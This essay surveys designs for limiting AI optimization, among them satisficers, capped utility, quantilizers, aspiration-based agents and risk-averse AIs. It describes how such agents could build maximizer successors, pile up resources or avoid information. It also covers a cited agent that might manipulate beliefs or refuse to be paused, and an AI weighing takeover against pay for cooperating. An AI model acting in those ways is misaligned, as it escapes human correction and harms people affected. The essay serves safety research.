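The word "want" in the title is too strong for the first two steps, which show only that the satisficer has no objection to the change. Several readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change either. The third step gives it a reason only if it prefers less effort or considers easy plans first. Even so, as Armstrong put it in a 2017 sequel, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, maximizing is compatible with satisficing, but not the opposite. A satisficer may therefore drift into maximizing, after which it isn't similarly free to drift back.

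In some cases a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximizer. A reader called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meet her threshold. She could also meet it without rewriting herself by choosing a whole policy in advance that includes refusing the nine, but she would then behave like a maximizer in this game.

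A ban on self-modification would not be enough. Another reader pointed out that building a separate maximizer to gather resources is often an easy way to reach a target, and that the maximizer may keep going after the satisficer has met its target.

### Capping utility instead

People sometimes use "satisficer" for a different agent, which maximizes a utility function with a cap. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips, up to a maximum of nine. A gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer could accept it. The capped agent values the gamble at only 9/10^100 and would rather make nine paperclips.

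The capped agent is already a maximizer, though, so it keeps trying to raise its expected utility long after Armstrong's satisficer would have stopped. If the capped agent is 99% sure of having nine paperclips, its expected utility is 8.91. Raising its confidence to 99.9% increases this to 8.991, so it has reason to count the paperclips again, buy better sensors and guard the warehouse.

Designers could subtract utility for the resources the agent uses. If each extra check lowers utility by 0.01 units, the agent stops checking when another check would raise its chance of success by less than about 0.11 percentage points. This works only for resources that the designers have thought to include in the penalty.

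### Robustness as something to maximize

Neither Armstrong nor the advocates of robust satisficing apply these points to it, so what follows is an inference from the definitions. A robust satisficer accepts any result above its target, but it looks for the most robust option, so it maximizes robustness.

In the earlier rainfall example, decision 2 had a payoff of 12 − |u − 5|, where u is the rainfall, and an info-gap robustness of 4 at a target of 8. If the agent could build a reserve that raised every payoff by r, its robustness would rise to 4 + r. A larger reserve would always be better, so this agent has an open-ended reason to acquire resources.

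An agent that counts the scenarios in which its plan succeeds can reach a point where it has nothing left to gain. In the water example, Plan B missed its target only in a long power cut, so buying generators for the pumps might let it succeed in all four scenarios. But an agent that can think of new scenarios might add one in which the generators fail, and another in which the city council switches the agent off. Each addition would give it a reason to seek more equipment or more control.

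A designer could set a minimum level of robustness and let the agent accept any option above it. The agent would then be in the same position as Armstrong's satisficer, because building a robustness maximizer would also exceed the minimum.

### Quantilizers and target bands

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which avoids extreme actions by choosing partly at random. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks those actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. If one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution would create a dangerous maximizer, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking such an action in any one decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, however, the chance of taking at least one could reach about 63%.

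*MONA* (2025) notes that quantilization needs a reliable distribution of returns and that it is hard to judge what counts as good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worth using as a safeguard.

Armstrong's sequel considers an agent that wants its expected utility to stay inside a band, such as 4 to 6. This agent has a reason not to become a maximizer, since a maximizer would overshoot the band. But its preferences can be very odd. Suppose three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, someone will remove one at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it commits in advance to a choice for every pair, the only commitments that average between 4 and 6 are circular, such as choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0.

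The band also doesn't rule out extreme behaviour. The agent could toss a coin to choose between a ruthless plan worth 10 and a useless one worth 0, which gives an expected utility of 5. Armstrong therefore thought the design was no real improvement on a satisficer. He added that such an agent might avoid information, because learning the truth could move its expected utility outside the band.

### Aspiration-based agents

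*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) presents a more developed design, in which the agent has no utility function to maximize. The user chooses one or more quantities to track and specifies an aspiration set, which contains all the acceptable combinations of their expected totals. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning that the average of any two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

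#### Passing the aspiration from step to step

The agent plans with a Markov decision process in which it never returns to a state it has left. For each state and action, it works out which expected totals are still feasible. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, and others that would pull the expected total in different directions.
2. It gives each candidate its own aspiration, by moving the current aspiration just far enough to fit inside what that action makes feasible and shrinking it if necessary.
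3. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the weighted average of their aspirations lies inside the current one. Within that limit, it makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
4. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, observes the next state, and sets an aspiration for the steps that remain.

Suppose an agent should release an expected total of 9 to 11 units of water over two days (the numbers are invented). On the first day it opens a valve that releases either 4 or 8 units with equal probability, an average of 6. On the second day it can release either 10 units or none. The feasible expected totals run from 6 to 16, so the agent can keep its aspiration of 9 to 11 unchanged. After the first day, it aims for an expected 3 to 5 further units, whether 4 or 8 came out. If its free choice for the second day is to release 10 units, it does so with a probability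 of 0.5, the highest that keeps the expected release at or below 5. The expected total is then 6 + 5 = 11, which is within the aspiration.

When there are several quantities, the feasible sets have complicated shapes. The agent replaces each one with a simpler shape that fits inside it, such as a triangle for two quantities. Each corner is the result of following one fixed reference policy.

#### What the guarantee covers

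Dima and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist, so an agent that starts with an achievable aspiration will fulfil it in expectation. Computing time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states and polynomially with the number of quantities. They do not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

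The guarantee holds only on average. In the water example, the actual total would be 4, 8, 14 or 18 units, never between 9 and 11. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce this spread. The guarantee also depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. If the valve really released only 2 units each time, the same choices would give an expected total of 7. An aspiration-based agent is therefore not a robust satisficer, although a designer might try to combine the two ideas.

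#### Choosing among acceptable actions

Because many policies fulfil the same aspiration, the agent can use other criteria to choose its candidate actions:

- **Randomness:** an action drawn at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.
- **Disordering potential:** the agent avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. If it could choose among n certain endings, this potential is ln n, or about 0.7 for two endings and 6.9 for a thousand.
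- **Closeness to a default policy:** the agent stays near a policy learned from, for example, people doing similar tasks.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures outright, since that would be another form of extreme optimization. Instead, the agent combines them into a score for each action and is more likely to choose actions with better scores.

Whether the agent stays a satisficer depends largely on these criteria. An upper limit on the aspiration gives the agent a reason not to hand control to a maximizer that would exceed it. But the agent reaches its aspiration by mixing actions that have opposite effects, which was Armstrong's worry about bands. The aspiration also does not constrain quantities the user did not choose to track, so the agent could build a maximizer of something else. A low disordering potential might discourage this, but nobody has proved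 that it would.

### Work since 2025

Heitzig's later work returns to a softened form of maximizing. The agent in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tries to increase people's power to pursue their own goals, without always taking the highest-scoring action. The paper reports desirable behaviour in a small simulated world, but warns that the agent might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. It leaves open whether these effects are bad, since they occur only when they increase total human power, but they are clearly a defect for anyone who wants an agent that people can always stop.

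*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers theoretical support for optimizing less. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the objective in astronomical detail. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still use the imperfect objective to improve on the present. This supports limiting optimization in general, and satisficing is only one way to do that.

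Two other papers concern the target itself. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that values each action at

(its share of past trials) × (its average reward − target).

Suppose an agent has tried X 80 times, with an average reward of 0.4, and Y 20 times, with an average of 0.5. It values each action by multiplying the action's share of trials by its average reward minus the target. With a target of 0.3, X is worth 0.08 and Y 0.04, so the agent stays with X. With a target of 0.6, X is worth −0.16 and Y −0.02, so it switches to Y. If no action can reach the target, the less-tried actions keep looking better, and the agent keeps switching instead of settling on one.

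Agents can also change their targets. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) revisits a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus examined 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two optimization problems. The programs often changed their thresholds during a search, which Rosenfeld and Kraus compared to people giving up unrealistic goals. Lowering a target in this way is usually harmless, but an agent that raised its target whenever it succeeded would behave much like a maximizer.

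### Plans that a robust agent drops

Even an agent that never changes its rule may not carry out its own plans. Suppose the water system has exactly one fault, either a burst main, a failed pump or a contaminated tank. The probability of a burst main is one third, and the agent has no idea how to divide the remaining two thirds between the pump and the tank. It can order parts for the main or for the pump, and it already has what it needs to clean the tank.

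| Plan | Burst main | Failed pump | Contaminated tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order main parts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Order pump parts | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ordering pump parts has an expected score of about 67 no matter how the two thirds divide. Ordering main parts has an expected score between 33 and 100, depending on the division. An agent that applies maximin to expected scores therefore plans to order pump parts. A robust satisficer with a target of 40 does too, because ordering pump parts meets that target at every admissible division, while ordering main parts does not.

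Then a sensor rules out contamination, and the agent updates each admissible probability assignment in the usual way. The probability of a burst main is now between one third and 1, and the probability of a failed pump is between 0 and two thirds. The lowest expected scores are 33 for main parts and 0 for pump parts, so the maximin agent switches to main parts. The robust satisficer also switches, because main parts reach the target over three quarters of the original range of divisions, while pump parts reach it over only two thirds.

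This can cost the agent money in every scenario. Suppose it starts with an order for main parts, pays a supplier $1 to change it to pump parts, and pays another $1 to change it back if the sensor rules out contamination. Whichever fault occurred, it would have done better to leave the order alone. This is a money pump that exploits changes of plan. An expected utility maximizer avoids it because its preference is the same before and after the reading. It prefers pump parts if it thinks a failed pump is more likely than a burst main, and main parts if it thinks the reverse.

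The example has the same structure as the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn with balls of three colours, which *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) adapted to study how people respond to new information. The conflict is general. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) cites a theorem by Epstein and Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only expected utility maximizers avoid such reversals.

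An agent that follows a regret-based rule can reverse its plans even without new information. In an earlier example, an agent with a regret-based target chose H when G, H and J were available, but G when J was not. If it plans to choose H and the deadline for J then passes, it will switch to G. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that minimizes its largest regret avoids these reversals if it keeps expired options in the comparison. Once new information arrives, keeping them is no longer enough to prevent reversals.

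### Ways to keep a plan

The simplest remedy is to make the agent stick to its original plan and order pump parts, even though its own rule now favours main parts. This means giving up what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. People who dislike unknown probabilities face the same choice. In the experiment reported in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), most such people violated either consequentialism or consistency over time, while most who were indifferent to unknown probabilities satisfied both.

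A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will choose later and plans around it, an approach that *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes as standard. The water agent would foresee the switch and never pay for pump parts. But it would also prefer not to see the sensor reading, because without it the agent could keep its guaranteed expected score of 67. This aversion to information would be worrying in an agent that is supposed to notice danger. Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss it as a drawback of sophistication in a critique of theories of ambiguity aversion.

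Another remedy, called rectangularity, requires the agent's set of probabilities to include every combination of a probability for the sensor reading and a probability for what follows it. The water agent would then have to include a probability of one for a burst main, although it knows that the probability is one third. The maximin agent would order main parts from the start and never switch, but only because it had discarded that knowledge. Halpern and Leung note that real problems often fail to satisfy the condition.

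How the agent learns also matters. Halpern and Leung consider a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If an agent updates each probability separately, its range is still 0.25 to 0.75 after 100 flips, so it has learned nothing about the coin. They propose giving more weight to the probabilities that predicted the evidence better. If the robust satisficer weighted the divisions this way after the sensor reading, pump parts would reach the target on divisions with 78% of the total weight and main parts on divisions with 66%, so it would keep its plan. However, these weights work much like probabilities about probabilities, which many proponents of robust satisficing hoped to avoid.

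Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, offer a compromise in which the agent needs probabilities only for what it will observe, and may judge its options by their worst cases after observing it. If the water agent puts the chance of contamination at 0.3, it values main parts at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 33.3, or about 53, and pump parts at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. It orders main parts and has no reason to change its mind. This approach suits an agent with a good record of similar readings but little idea of what causes them. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may lack probabilities for the readings too.

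### Is risk aversion stable?

The risk-averse agent avoids these reversals because it maximizes expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Thornley and MacAskill argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* that it would also keep its attitude to risk after thinking about it. A common argument against risk aversion is that gambles become safer in bulk. The earlier agent with $10 and a logarithmic utility function chose $40 over a coin flip for $100, but it would rather have 100 such flips than $4,000. Once it realizes that it or its copies will face many gambles, it may start to ignore risk. But with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function, an agent that rejects one gamble also rejects any number of independent repeats of that gamble.

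This makes the agent consistent, though not obviously sensible. The 100 flips pay $5,000 on average and have less than a 2% chance of paying under $4,000, yet at α = 0.01 the agent takes the $4,000. The utilities differ by about 3 × 10^−17, which is too small a difference for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent when both are so close to 1. A real AI could only approximate the function, so it might treat the two options as equal and choose between them based on some other preference. Thornley and MacAskill concede that approximations may be vulnerable to the usual arguments, but reply that an AI cannot fix its computational limits by changing its preferences.

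The agent has a better reason than Armstrong's satisficer to avoid creating a risk-neutral successor, because it would judge the successor's gambles by its own utility function. This reason is stronger when the pay is higher. A 51% chance of $394 has an expected utility of 0.50008, against 0.5 for an even chance of the whole universe, so a successor that chose the gamble on the universe would lower the agent's expected utility by only 0.00008. At ten times the pay, the difference would be about 0.01, which is another reason to pay well above the minimum.

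An agent that cares about more than money might also see takeover as a way to make the future more predictable. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that wants paperclips, in a world where small events eventually have large and unpredictable effects on how many exist. They calculate that the minimum number of paperclips the AI would accept in return for cooperating would rise only from 392.95 to 393.18, however large these effects are. The increase is small because the calculation assumes that the AI would face as much uncertainty after a failed rebellion as after cooperating.

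The stability argument shows only that the preferences have none of the usual defects. Risk neutrality also satisfies the four axioms and gives the same answer for one gamble as for many. If training left an AI with inconsistent attitudes to risk, resolving them could lead it to either set of preferences. Rethink Priorities' finding that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral suggests that caution is not the automatic result.

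The AI's attitude to money could also change while its deeper preferences stayed the same. Suppose it is risk-averse about paperclips, with α = 0.01 per paperclip. If a paperclip costs $1, the AI will cooperate for about $393 in the usual example. If the price rises to $10,000, its α per dollar falls to 0.000001, and the AI will need about $3.9 million to cooperate.
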